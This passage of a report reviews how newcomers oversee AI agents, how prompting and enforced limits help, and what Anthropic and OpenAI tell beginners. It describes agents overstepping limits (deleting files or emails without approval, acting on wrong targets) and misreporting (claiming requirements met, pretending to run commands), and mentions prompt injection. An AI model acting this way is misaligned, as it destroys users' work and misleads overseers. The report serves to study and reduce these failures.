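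There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the percentages represent two of 12 defects for the beginners and eight of 14 for the advanced programmers. A sample of 36 could also easily be too small to show a modest benefit from experience with agents. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a person has to know how refunds should work to think of testing one, and using an agent every day doesn't teach that. The accountant who is new to agents already has that kind of knowledge about sales totals.

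Users may also learn less from experience with agents than one would hope, because they learn only from the errors they discover. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, asked 73 experienced users about 23 kinds of failure. The kinds they rated most severe tended to be the ones they thought hardest to notice. People who had experienced a failure rated it easier to notice than people who only thought it plausible. Experience could make failures easier to notice, but the difference could also arise because people who missed a failure would have answered that it had never happened to them.

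Even people skilled in the work miss some of an agent's errors. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh and found that 99.1 percent had at some point accepted AI-generated code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. That figure includes anyone who had done so even once, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Developers who read the code carefully reported accepting fewer bugs, but seniority did not predict how well developers understood the code.

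Beginners often know the risks. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who build software through prompts, divided equally into non-developers, novices and professionals. All three groups had similar views of the code's strengths and weaknesses. But about 45 percent of professionals said they always checked it before use, and the only people who admitted to never checking were non-developers. Automated tests don't easily replace this checking, because they can be a poor fit for non-technical users and for tasks outside traditional programming, as *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues.

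### Showing users what the agent did

If people miss errors because they look only at the result, showing them the agent's steps might help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm who had some knowledge of agents. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser and lists its actions with summaries and screenshots.

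In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks such as working out what a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of 12 completed attempts at that task ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated one. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them reached the right figure. The information was in the agent's record, but people found the record long and repetitive. One participant saw that the agent was not on the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

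The second study compared three ways of summarising an agent's steps for people judging its finished answer. Participants recognised 39 percent of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the process, 52 percent with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65 percent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The ranking is tentative because each display came with different tasks. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart shows little besides that process, and an agent can follow a sensible plan but still get the answer wrong by misreading one page.

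For the third study, the researchers built the list of requirements and assumptions into the full record, with links to the evidence, and compared this with the ordinary display. Participants who caught an error took about 230 seconds on average with the new display, compared with 271 with the ordinary one. Accuracy rose from 73 to 77 percent, which is not a meaningful change with so few people. Judging by the published averages, participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with either display, but their confidence in those answers was higher with the new one, at 4.8 rather than 3.6 on a seven-point scale. The researchers suspect that the green check marks beside completed requirements raised it. The marks were based on the agent's own account, so a requirement got one even when the agent wrongly said it had met it.

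### How experienced developers oversee agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (June 2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who used agents regularly at work, 12 of them at Microsoft. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They restricted what it could do, wrote standing instructions, worked out a plan with it and split large jobs into pieces small enough to review. They rarely watched it work, partly because the pieces were small and quickly done.

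Many users relied on shortcuts to check the agent's work. They assumed that the agent had done what the agreed plan said, or that the code was correct because it passed its tests. They skimmed summaries and lists of changes for anything odd. They also tended to trust the agent most in the areas they knew least about. One user had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

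The mid-2025 interviews describe habits, not results, so they cannot show how many errors these shortcuts let through. Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of how many get through when people rely on passing tests. When their review fails, experienced developers can at least fall back on small tasks, restricted access and a version history. A newcomer who copies only the quick glance at the end has none of these. The developers simply trusted the agent on unfamiliar work, and for someone who is also new to the job, all of the work is unfamiliar.

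### What a newcomer would need to know

A general caution that agents make mistakes only repeats what most people already believe. It leaves out that there can be a serious error even when the agent's report is cheerful, the run finishes without error messages and the test passes, and that users' sense of having checked properly is poor evidence.

New users could learn to ask what would look different if the agent's work were wrong. If the agent was asked to total figures from twelve regional spreadsheets, for example, they would count how many it read before looking at the total. Asking the agent which assumptions it made may also help, though its answer can leave out the one that matters.

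It would also help if users chose a check before the task starts, based on how serious an error would be. Someone who waits until they feel suspicious will check hardest just after a failure and least after a long run of successes, though neither is much evidence of how the next task will go. Users who can't think of a check that would expose an error need somebody who knows the work, or a task whose result they can judge. For instance, the owner of a new website could ask a competent friend to try to get past the login page.

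## What careful prompting prevents and what it does not

A careful prompt is supposed to prevent errors that a check would catch only after the agent had made them. It works best against errors caused by missing information, and much less well when the agent misreads, forgets or ignores what the user wrote.

### How a gap becomes an action

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) points out that whether a prompt is underspecified depends on its context as well as its wording. "Delete the draft" is clear in a folder with one draft but underspecified in a folder with three. An agent that picks one of the three and deletes it has acted on an assumption about the user.

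Everyday requests are full of such gaps. Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *AppWorld-UL*, give the example of someone who asks an agent to return "the shirt I bought last week" after buying several. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, spent two weeks collecting the queries that three junior researchers put to an agent that writes research reports. They compared the first and final wordings in 203 cases where the researcher had reworded the query. In 176 of them, the final query contained information missing from the first. Of these 176 first queries, 45 percent left out the scope, such as a period or place, 37 percent a precise technical term, and 33 percent a preference about the answer. Three people are a tiny sample. Some gaps may come from carelessness, but people often can't state a need precisely because they don't yet understand it.

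Wen and colleagues then removed such details from test queries. The agents tended to fill the gaps with what they had learned in training, and often went ahead without asking even when they recognised that something was missing. Their reports met the original need less well, but the citations were about as accurate as before, so checking the sources would not reveal the problem.

### One request, improved step by step

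As an invented example, suppose that a law teacher asks an agent to "renumber the pages in my old notes". The request resembles the task William Baude described, but the cause of that deletion is unknown, so a better prompt might not have prevented it. The agent has to decide which notes are old, whether the numbering restarts in each file, and whether to tidy up anything else it finds. The teacher could add six things:

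1. Scope. "The notes are the 14 Word files in the folder Contracts 2023. Number them as one continuous document." This addresses work on the wrong files, and settles one question about the result.
2. Forbidden actions. "Change only page numbers and references to them. Don't delete, move or rename any file." This addresses unrequested cleaning up, such as the removal of an older version that looks like a duplicate.
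3. A copy to work on. "Work in the copy I have made, Contracts 2023 copy, and leave the original alone." The copy prevents no error, but makes most errors reversible. The teacher should make it personally, since an agent can also make mistakes while copying.
4. A plan to show first. "Before changing anything, list the files in order with their new page ranges and wait for my approval." This exposes wrong assumptions while they are still harmless. If the agent has sorted the files alphabetically, for instance, Class 10 will come before Class 2, and the teacher will see that at a glance.
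5. A condition for stopping. "If a file won't open or a reference has no clear match, stop and ask me." This addresses guesses that become actions. It works only if the agent notices the obstacle.
6. A check of the result. "When you finish, list each file's first and last page and anything you left unchanged." This addresses silent defects and incomplete reports. The teacher should still count the files and open a few.

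The request has grown from 7 words to 104, which is too long for many small jobs. A user who wants a shorter request should keep the scope and the copy, because the scope takes only a few seconds to write and the copy protects against errors that nobody thought to forbid.

### With and without the missing information

Several experiments have measured how much worse agents perform when instructions leave something out. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 48 tasks, such as setting the permissions on a shared folder, and made the goal, the context or the constraints vague or removed them. Twenty agents, each a combination of a model and a surrounding program, attempted each version three times. A run succeeded if the agent finished the task and broke none of its constraints.

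With complete instructions, 76.5 percent of runs succeeded. When the instructions left out the goal, the figure fell to 12.5 percent, mostly because the agents didn't finish. When the instructions left out the constraints, the agents finished the task in 77.5 percent of runs, slightly more often than with complete instructions, but broke a rule every time.

The test behind that last result was harsher than it looks, because Huang and colleagues graded the agents on rules that were no longer in the instructions and gave them tools that could be used to break those rules. A human assistant would probably have broken some too. But users often put agents in the same position, for example when they forget to mention that a folder holds the only signed copies of their contracts. The agent then finishes the job, and the user sees no sign that anything went wrong.

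Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, also removed details from tasks, then gave the agents a tool to question a simulated user. Chen and colleagues built 516 tasks in simulated shopping, music and other everyday apps in which the agent had to consult the user. They also tested GPT-5.5 when it had the user's knowledge from the start. In the table, the figures for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 come from Pu and colleagues, and the averages over 20 systems come from Huang and colleagues.

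| System and task | Complete information | Information missing | Missing, but the agent can ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% |
| 20 systems, goal missing | 76.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% (estimate) |
| 20 systems, constraints missing | 76.5% | 0% | 3.2% (estimate) |
| GPT-5.5, everyday apps | 78.1% | not tested | 41.8% |

The rows are not comparable. Pu and colleagues counted a task as a success if one of three attempts worked, chose tasks that these models could already do, and deliberately included gaps that made agents fail. Huang and colleagues did not answer the agents' questions. Their estimates assume that an agent that asked would have received a full answer and then done as well as it would have with complete instructions. The drops show that the missing information matters, but they don't show how often ordinary requests go wrong.

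For actions that can do damage, the most important detail may be the target. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 32 versions of each of 69 routine jobs in running software, such as deleting outdated branches of a project. When the instruction named a unique target, 67.9 percent of the runs in which an agent acted were safe and correct. When it used a phrase that fitted several candidates, such as "the old one", only 8.6 percent were, and actions on a wrong target rose from 9.6 to 75.1 percent. Vagueness about the intended action did less harm. Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would hit a shared or live system (64.0 percent of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5 percent).

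These were mostly smaller models that newer ones have since replaced, and they ran with all confirmations switched off. Ji and colleagues say naming the exact target is the easiest way for a user to reduce overstepping. Even with a unique target, agents still overstepped in about a third of the runs in which they acted, although some of those instructions were vague in other ways.

Stating limits also helps, but estimates of how much differ widely. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless requests, such as tidying a folder in which an old-looking file held the only copy of a system's passwords. In 76 scenarios run in Claude Code, removing an explicit statement of what the agent was allowed to do raised the share of runs with an out-of-scope action from 0 to 17.1 percent for the model GLM-4.6 and from 3.9 to 15.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a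 larger and more varied set of scenarios, the difference for GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points.

The choice of product mattered more than the wording of the prompt. In tests by Qu and colleagues, Sonnet 4.6 went out of scope in 27.7 percent of runs in Claude Code without its permission checks, and in 1.1 percent of runs in OpenHands, an open-source agent program that asks before continuing.

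### Whether the agent asks

Careful prompting would be largely unnecessary if agents asked about every important gap. The agents that Huang and colleagues tested asked in 31.8 percent of runs when the goal was missing, but in only 4.9 percent when the constraints were, probably because an agent can't get far without a goal but can proceed without knowing what is prohibited. Ji and colleagues found that agents asked more as the target became vaguer, since a question like "which branch do you mean?" is easy to formulate, but asked few extra questions as the danger increased. Users can therefore rely on agents a little to ask about the goal, but hardly at all to ask what must be protected. Huang and colleagues accordingly advise users to state constraints first.

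A vague phrase can be worse than an obvious gap. Pu and colleagues noticed that references like "the file" often led agents to make confident wrong assumptions, whereas removing the reference could make them notice that something was missing. In tests by Huang and colleagues, agents did worse with a missing goal than with an ambiguous one, but they also asked more than twice as often when the goal was missing. In the estimates that assume their questions are answered, agents did better with the missing goal, at 36.6 percent against 31.6. So an obvious gap does less harm than a vague phrase if somebody answers the agent's questions, and more if nobody does.

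A user can also encourage an agent to ask questions. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one condition that the user was waiting to answer and that it should not guess, and in another that the user was very busy. It asked 266 questions over 300 trials in the first condition and 124 in the second. Its average score for partial progress was 25.6 points higher in the first condition and 16.7 points higher in the second than when it had no way to ask. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an older programming study, found that models rarely asked questions unless the prompt made them. When it did, their results improved by up to 74 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 percent of the performance it had with full information.

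Asking more questions does not always help. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97 percent of trials on one of Pu and colleagues' test sets, and gained less per question than the other models. *Asking What Matters* (2026) warns that excess questions can waste users' effort without improving the result. New users who have to answer several trivial questions may also pay less attention to later ones.

### Expertise in 400,000 sessions

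In nearly all of these experiments, researchers or their models wrote the instructions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) instead analyses about 400,000 real Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people, from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude read the transcripts and rated the user's expertise at the task in each session on a five-point scale. A session counted as a verified success if the user achieved what they set out to do and the transcript contained hard evidence of it, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's explicit confirmation. Sessions rated novice met this standard 15 percent of the time, against 28 to 33 percent for sessions rated intermediate or higher.

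The study can't show how much of this gap is due to good prompting. The rating was based on three signals: how precisely users framed their directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct them. One of Anthropic's examples of an expert is an accountant who has never used the programming language Python but can specify exactly which rules a script must enforce. The same knowledge lets the accountant notice when the script gets a case wrong. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad occupation group, but none of these controls separates the effect of the prompt from that of the user's knowledge.

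The rating and the outcome also come from the same transcript. If Claude keeps correcting the user, the session may look like a novice's and may also be more likely to end badly. Users who ask for tests are more likely to leave the hard evidence that verified success requires, even if other users' results are just as good. On the looser measure of at least partial success, the gap is proportionally much smaller, with rates of 77 percent for novices and 91 to 92 percent for the rest.

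"Novice" here refers to a person's knowledge of the subject, not their experience with agents. A senior engineer who has used Claude Code for years would count as a novice when asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, which suggests that a working grasp of the subject is enough for most of the benefit.

### Requests and enforced limits

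Even a carefully worded instruction is a request that the agent may misread, forget or ignore. If the agent doesn't have permission to delete files in a folder, the operating system blocks the deletion in any of these cases. A backup on a disconnected drive also survives, because the agent can't reach it.

Agents sometimes break even explicit instructions, as Jason Lemkin and the developer with the Windows junctions found. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one way this can happen. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so many agent programs replace the earlier conversation with a summary when a session gets long. The researchers asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and added, "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before the summary. Afterwards, when the user wrote something like "continue",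 it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the instruction.

Repeating the instruction straight after the summary reduced the number to 13, so the agent still sometimes disregarded an instruction it had just received. The experiment used one open-weight model, and other models may do better. Wang and colleagues also built a program that stores such instructions separately and adds them back to the summary. It kept more than 90 percent of them, but a user can't add this program by writing a better prompt.

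Professional developers rely on requests too. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) examined the constraints that programs place on the language models they use. Of the constraints applied in the prompt, 67 percent were only requests, because the program never checked whether the model followed them. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls such instructions "Pretty Please" prompts. It accepts them as guidance but argues that software should enforce any rule precise enough for software to check. Software could check "Delete nothing in this folder," for example, but "keep my lecturing style" is too vague.

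Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* that better prompting would not fix the unrequested changes they observed in programming agents, because the agents misuse their tools. Their remedy, which combined purpose-built tools with written guidelines, reduced misbehaviour by 52 percent in one agent and 32 percent in another. Because the remedy included written guidelines, these results don't show that wording is useless.

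The law teacher can enforce three of the six additions by copying the notes and giving the agent access only to the copy. The scope, the ban on touching other files and the protection of the original then no longer depend on the agent following the prompt. The plan, the stopping condition and the final list still do, unless the product enforces a pause. Enforced limits can also have gaps, as the Windows junctions and the loss of PocketOS's backups showed.

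### Who should carry the burden

One objection to this advice is that it shifts responsibility for preventing errors from the vendor to the person least able to prevent them. The vendor has seen how agents fail and can change the product, while a first-time user hasn't yet seen anything go wrong. To forbid an agent to delete files through a junction, a user has to know what a junction is. New users are also likely to leave out constraints, which agents ask about least. The vendor's examples don't show careful prompting either. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork, a research preview* suggests the prompt "Organize my Downloads folder. Group by type and project," which names a folder and a goal but sets no limits.

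The usual reply is that only the user knows what is precious to them. A vendor can't tell which of two similar photographs someone would be heartbroken to lose. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) supports this reply, concluding that the performance lost to underspecified prompts can hardly be recovered without what the user knows. It also reports average gains of 15 to 82 percent when prompts followed guidelines on what to include for the task.

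The reply is right that users have the knowledge, but that doesn't mean they must volunteer it. The same guidelines also improved results when models used them to ask for the missing information. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to ask for clarification, which did so on 85.6 percent of vague instructions in one test. The software around the model also matters. Ji and colleagues found that the same small OpenAI model asked questions in 31.8 percent of runs inside OpenAI's own Codex program and in 10.5 percent inside another program. Some protections require no knowledge about the user, such as a bin from which any deleted file, important or not, can be recovered.

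Users then only have to name the target, say what they can't replace and answer the agent's questions. The accountant with the sales figures can do this well. Somebody building a first website may not know that one obscure file holds the only copy of the site's passwords, so they wouldn't mention it in a careful prompt or in answer to a good question. For that user, protection has to come from the product or from someone who knows the work.

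## What agent products tell new users

New users have some protection against many of the errors described so far if they make a backup, give the agent access to one folder and tell it what to leave alone. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish advice like this, but often leave it out of their pages for beginners. Someone can finish one of Anthropic's tutorials without learning that an agent might delete their files.

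### Four products compared

The table covers four products from these two vendors. It leaves out Google, Microsoft, Replit and Cursor, whose notices may be better or worse. "Unknown" means it is unclear what the vendor tells users, not that the vendor tells them nothing.

| | Claude Cowork (mostly November 2026) | Claude Code (July to November 2026) | Codex (May 2026) | ChatGPT's agent features (2025 to 2026) |
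|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the vendor say the agent may sound sure when it is wrong? | No, only that it can make mistakes | No, only that it can make mistakes | Not in the quickstart | Unknown, though OpenAI said at launch that the agent could make mistakes |
| Does it name irreversible loss? | Yes, permanent deletion | Only in the manual, for remote systems | Not in the quickstart | Unknown |
| Does it say what to do first? | Yes: limit access and keep backups | Partly: start in a project folder | Partly: save a version of the code, but not in the app instructions | Partly: try a familiar task |
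| Does it explain how to prompt? | In tutorials, not on the safety page | Yes, in the quickstart | Yes, through sample prompts | Unknown |
| Do users meet the warning before the first task? | A one-line disclaimer (in January); the rest is on help pages | Two short notes in the product, at an unknown point | The advice on saving a version comes after the first task | Unknown |
| Must users acknowledge it? | Unknown | They must confirm that they trust a new folder | Unknown | Unknown |

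None of the Cowork, Claude Code or Codex pages compared here explains that an agent's closing report can read the same whether or not the work is sound. This is the most important omission, and it is shown in the first row.

### Cowork's launch warning

Cowork lets people who don't program use the abilities of a programming agent, so its warnings have to work for readers who may never have heard of version history. When Anthropic announced Cowork in January 2026, it warned users about deleted files and the need for clear guidance. It also acknowledged that Cowork might be a reader's first tool that goes beyond conversation, and recommended precautions "particularly while you learn how it works". Anthropic deserves credit for mentioning deleted files on launch day, since a company has little commercial reason to do so.

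The wording was less good, because the phrase "if it's instructed to" suggests that files are at risk only when a user asks for a deletion. In the backup and junction cases, files were at risk without such a request. The announcement advised users to give clear guidance but left the other precautions to the help centre. It ended by encouraging people to experiment and to "try things you don't expect to work", without saying that this is fine for a folder of copies but bad advice for a folder of originals.

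### The safety page in November

Anthropic's safety page for Cowork, in a copy from November 24, 2026, is far more detailed than the launch warning, and a newcomer could act on its advice. It explains that the harm from an error depends mostly on what Claude can see and what it is allowed to do. Besides the advice on backups and a dedicated folder, the page covers scheduled tasks, which run when nobody is watching. It advises users to begin with low-risk work such as summaries, check the results after each run, and schedule nothing that sends messages or spends money. It also explains that when Claude operates the screen directly, it can open, change or delete files outside the folders the user has connected.

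However, the page omits January's useful warning that Claude may misinterpret an instruction and the advice on how to word one. It is mostly about prompt injection, an attack in which somebody hides instructions in a web page, email or document that the agent will read. The phrase "prompt injection" appears eight times and the word "mistakes" twice. Even the advice to keep backups comes under the heading "Protect yourself from malicious attackers". Someone who only wants to sort their photographs and doesn't expect to be attacked might well skip that part and miss the best protection against ordinary errors.

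Anthropic has good reasons to give attacks a lot of space. Few users would think of them unprompted, and limiting what an agent can access helps against both attacks and mistakes. But attacks and mistakes can look different to someone watching. An agent under attack may start doing something unrelated to the request, while an agent that deletes the wrong contract as a duplicate seems to be tidying up, as asked. Anthropic's advice to watch for files the user never mentioned would also catch some ordinary errors. For instance, William Baude was at lunch while an agent updating page numbers was deleting a syllabus. If he had been watching, this advice might have helped him notice.

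The advice about attacks is also hard to follow. On launch day, Willison (2026) objected in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent* that it was unfair to ask people who don't program to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". The same advice was still on the page in November. Willison nonetheless considered Anthropic's warnings honest, because no vendor can guarantee that its defences will stop every future attack.

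Willison's screenshots also show a standing disclaimer at the bottom of the Cowork window in January, which read "Claude is AI and can make mistakes. Please double-check responses." This suits a chatbot, which produces only responses. An agent can accurately report what it did ("I deleted 212 duplicates") and still have damaged the user's files, so a disclaimer for an agent would at least need to ask users to check the files. It is unclear whether Cowork still shows the January disclaimer.

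### What Anthropic promises about deletion

In a November 8 copy of the safety page, Anthropic stated that Claude always asks before permanently deleting files, "in any mode". By November 24, Anthropic had revised the page to say that Claude asks by default and that this protection does not cover computer use. The revision suggests that the earlier promise was too broad. It came within three weeks of Baude's post about his lost notes, but it is unclear whether the two are connected.

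Anthropic did not make the correction everywhere. The November 24 page states the exception twice, but its list of safety measures still promises, without qualification, that Cowork requires explicit permission before permanently deleting any files. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, in a copy from the same day, and Anthropic's product page, in a copy from November 22, make the same promise with no exception. A user would have to read well into the safety page to find the exception.

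Even if the promise held in every mode, it would cover only permanent deletion, not overwriting. An agent could save this year's sales figures over last year's without deleting a file, and last year's figures would be lost unless another copy existed. A user who reads that deletion always needs approval may reasonably conclude that they don't need a backup.

### What a beginner reads first

A beginner is more likely to start with a tutorial than with a safety page. Anthropic's *Get started* page has a box marked "Important" near the top, which mentions "unique risks due to its agentic nature and internet access" and links to the safety page but doesn't name any of the risks. The other points in the box cover network settings and how to delete a task from the history.

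Further down, the page is more useful because Anthropic concedes that auto mode's automated check can miss risky actions, and tells users to stay close when a task involves money, messages or important files. It does not suggest a backup, although its first example of a task is organising the Downloads folder, and it says Claude can sort hundreds of files. Almost the only advice on what to tell Claude is that users who keep hitting their usage limits should say when they need only a quick answer.

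Anthropic's *Get started in Claude Cowork in three steps*, in a copy from June 2026, prepares people for their first task and mentions no risks. It urges them to connect their everyday services, because "The more you connect, the more of a task Cowork can complete". The safety page, by contrast, treats access as the main thing to limit. The tutorial suggests choosing a folder for one piece of work, but presents a broader directory as an equally good choice.

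The tutorial recommends that new users start with a task they have been putting off because it involves too many files or sources for one sitting. The result will also be too large to check in one sitting, so newcomers can judge it only by how it looks, and they don't yet know how the tool tends to behave. Anthropic's safety page gives more cautious advice, at least for computer use and scheduled tasks, where it recommends starting with something low-risk.

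In a longer tutorial, last seen in a copy from May, Anthropic suggests asking Claude to "Find identical photos and screenshots I can delete". This request has the advantage of leaving the deleting to the user. Anthropic also recommends describing a specific end state and starting with tasks that have clear boundaries. The tutorial doesn't mention backups or what happens if Claude misidentifies a duplicate.

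The best advice on prompting comes from *Best practices for getting started with Claude Cowork* by Lau (2026), Anthropic's growth marketing lead. Lau tells newcomers to start with a real task they know well and to have Claude repeat the request back and ask questions before it begins. This fits the evidence that agents ask too few questions unless told to, particularly about what they must not touch. Lau adds that users tend to assume Claude knows what is obvious to them.

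But Lau mentions only wasted time and tokens and the nuisance of fixing the result, not lost files. Lau also optimistically expects people who know what good work looks like to judge a result in 15 seconds. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment missed silent defects after far longer than that, and 15 seconds is hardly enough time to notice that a spreadsheet is missing a row.

Cowork's default setting also conflicts with Anthropic's safety page. Auto mode is becoming the default on every plan except Enterprise, but Anthropic recommends manual approval the first time someone uses a tool, plugin or site, which would cover much of a newcomer's first week.

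### Claude Code

Claude Code, which is meant for programmers, seems to be the only one of the four products known to both show users a caution and require a confirmation. *Claude Code Security Warning*, an undated post on a personal website, quotes two "security notes" from the product. The first tells users that Claude can make mistakes and that they should always review its responses, "especially when running code". The second tells them to use it only with code they trust, because of prompt injection. The post praises Anthropic for the notes but doubts that people will stop to think about them. It is unclear when the notes appear and whether users have to confirm that they have read them.

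Users have to confirm that they trust a folder the first time they start Claude Code in it. According to a November 24 copy of Anthropic's security manual, the program normally remembers the answer, except in the home directory, the folder that holds nearly everything a person keeps on a computer. There the question appears at every launch and no setting can turn it off. Anthropic advises starting in a project folder instead. The repeated question is a small nuisance that interrupts users when they are about to grant too much access, including those who never open the manual.

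The manual also warns about a limit that sounds firmer than it is. In manual mode, Claude Code asks before its file tools write outside the folder where it started, but a command the user approves can still write anywhere the user can. The rest of the manual is mostly about attacks. Its advice to review commands and verify changes to critical files would also help against ordinary mistakes, but it appears in a list about untrusted content.

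The beginners' guides are weaker. Anthropic's *Quickstart*, in a copy from September 20, begins sensibly with questions such as "what does this project do?", which Claude can answer just by reading files. It then moves on to a first change to the code and tells users to select "Yes" if Claude asks for approval. Approving this trivial change does no harm, but the exercise gives newcomers no practice in deciding whether to approve a change. The guide doesn't warn about mistakes or lost work.

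It does teach prompting in a list of tips at the end. One tip is to replace "fix the bug" with "fix the login bug where users see a blank screen after entering wrong credentials". The second prompt identifies the problem much better but still doesn't limit what Claude may change while fixing it.

A July copy of Anthropic's *Your first day in Claude Code* gives readers one minute to learn "the one safety rule", which is that Claude will always ask before it changes a file or runs a command. By September, according to the quickstart, Claude started in auto mode on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and in that mode it edits most files and runs most commands without asking. Anthropic may have revised the guide since July, and the guide seems to be aimed mainly at company accounts, many of which still start in manual mode. But a Pro subscriber who followed the July version in the autumn would have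 relied on a safeguard that was off by default.

The same guide tells readers that Git will undo an unexpected change. It usually will, but Git can't restore a file that nobody has added to it, and the agent that followed the Windows junctions destroyed the Git history along with the files.

### Codex

OpenAI's sample prompts for Codex are the most careful in these guides. A May 2026 copy of its *Quickstart* includes a prompt to build only the classic version of the game Snake, add no new dependencies unless truly required, and finish with a list of things for the user to check by hand. Another prompt, for fixing bugs, includes instructions to make no unrelated changes, not to invent errors or "pretend to run commands you cannot run", and to state what remains unknown when information is missing.

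These instructions are an indirect warning, since OpenAI presumably tells agents not to pretend because they sometimes do. But they are addressed to the agent, and a beginner who pastes the prompt may not realise that it also describes a risk to them.

The quickstart's advice on recovery is good but badly placed. OpenAI suggests saving a version of the code in Git before and after each task, so that changes are easy to reverse. This suggestion comes in step four, after the first task in step three. It appears in the instructions for using Codex in a code editor or terminal, but not in those for the desktop app, which OpenAI recommends. People who don't program will probably start with the app, and they would need different advice, such as to copy the folder first.

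A short warning matters less when the product limits the damage an error can do. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that on a user's own computer, Codex runs in a sandbox enforced by the operating system, which typically confines it to the current workspace. Network access is off by default. These limits don't protect the files in the workspace, which are the ones the user has asked Codex to change.

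### ChatGPT's agent features

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in 2025, it described the product as a beta version that could make mistakes, according to ITPro's *Everything you need to know about OpenAI's new agent for ChatGPT*. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns users not to trust ChatGPT agent* reports that Altman cautioned against relying on it too heavily, especially with sensitive or personal data, and said that some risks could not be predicted despite the product's safeguards and warnings. Chief executives rarely give such warnings in person. Altman's reached people who follow technology news, who are probably not the ones who most needed it.

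On the help page, OpenAI listed safeguards such as confirmations for high-impact actions and a "watch mode" that required supervision on certain sites. It said that these did not eliminate all risks and that users should keep monitoring the agent. As with Cowork, the risk it named was prompt injection.

According to Spur, a company that sells customer-service software, OpenAI has since replaced this agent with ChatGPT Work, launched on July 9, 2026. It is unclear what Work tells new users about mistakes or lost files. OpenAI's general advice to ChatGPT users is that the system can be inaccurate and that a person should stay involved in important work. CFOtech US reports that users of Work can decide what it may access and when it needs approval, but a new user could have these settings without knowing why to change them.

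OpenAI's release notes describe a choice between Chat, for quick questions, and Work, for completing tasks from end to end. Having to select Work may help, because it at least shows people that they are about to delegate something. Anthropic, by contrast, is removing the equivalent choice between Chat and Cowork.

### Promotion beside caution

The advertising for these products emphasises how little the user has to do. Anthropic promises Cowork customers that they will "come back to polished work" and recommends its cheapest paid plan for quick tasks such as organising a folder. The word "polished" is unfortunate because people check polished results less. Anthropic also tells customers several times on the page that they will review the work, and the page shows each step as Claude takes it.

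The slogan "Say what, not how" also conflicts with the page's own sample prompt, which takes about 70 words to request a weekly marketing presentation. The prompt names the source of each set of figures, describes the slides one by one, and asks Claude to mention anything it couldn't retrieve. That last request guards against the kind of silent omission OpenAI found in its own models. A newcomer would learn more about prompting by copying the sample than by following the slogan.

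In June, OpenAI promoted Codex as a productivity tool for everyone. The copy of the quickstart from a few weeks earlier discussed recovery only in terms of Git. In July, OpenAI advertised Work as able to "stay with a project for hours if needed", according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026). The help page for Work's predecessor recommended monitoring the agent, but few people will do that for hours. OpenAI also challenged people to try Work on a task they already knew well. It meant to show off the product, but this is also good safety advice because people find errors more easily in familiar work.

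### "Preview" as a warning

A label such as "research preview" or "beta" means that a product is unfinished, but users can't tell from it whether to expect a missing button or deleted files. Anthropic launched Cowork as a research preview and said it was releasing the product early to learn how people would use it. Its separate warning about deleted files was much more informative.

In the May tutorial, Anthropic still called Cowork a preview "with some known limitations". The list that follows includes the lack of a mobile version, chat sharing and memory between sessions, but it doesn't mention misread instructions or deleted files. Someone who checked it to learn what could go wrong might have concluded that the known problems were minor.

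Labels like this also disappear as products mature. In November, Anthropic's product page applied "research preview" only to computer use. That label is at least informative, because the deletion prompt doesn't apply to computer use, but the page doesn't explain this connection. The rest of Cowork no longer has the label, though it can still misjudge which of two contracts is the duplicate.

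## Whether disclaimers and expressed doubt change behaviour

Most people have seen some version of "AI can make mistakes" many times before they first try an agent. For the warning to protect them, they have to notice, understand, believe and act on it. Researchers have tested parts of this sequence, nearly always with chatbots or search tools that answer questions. The evidence is most discouraging on whether people notice the warning and whether they act on it.

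### Noticing a notice that never changes

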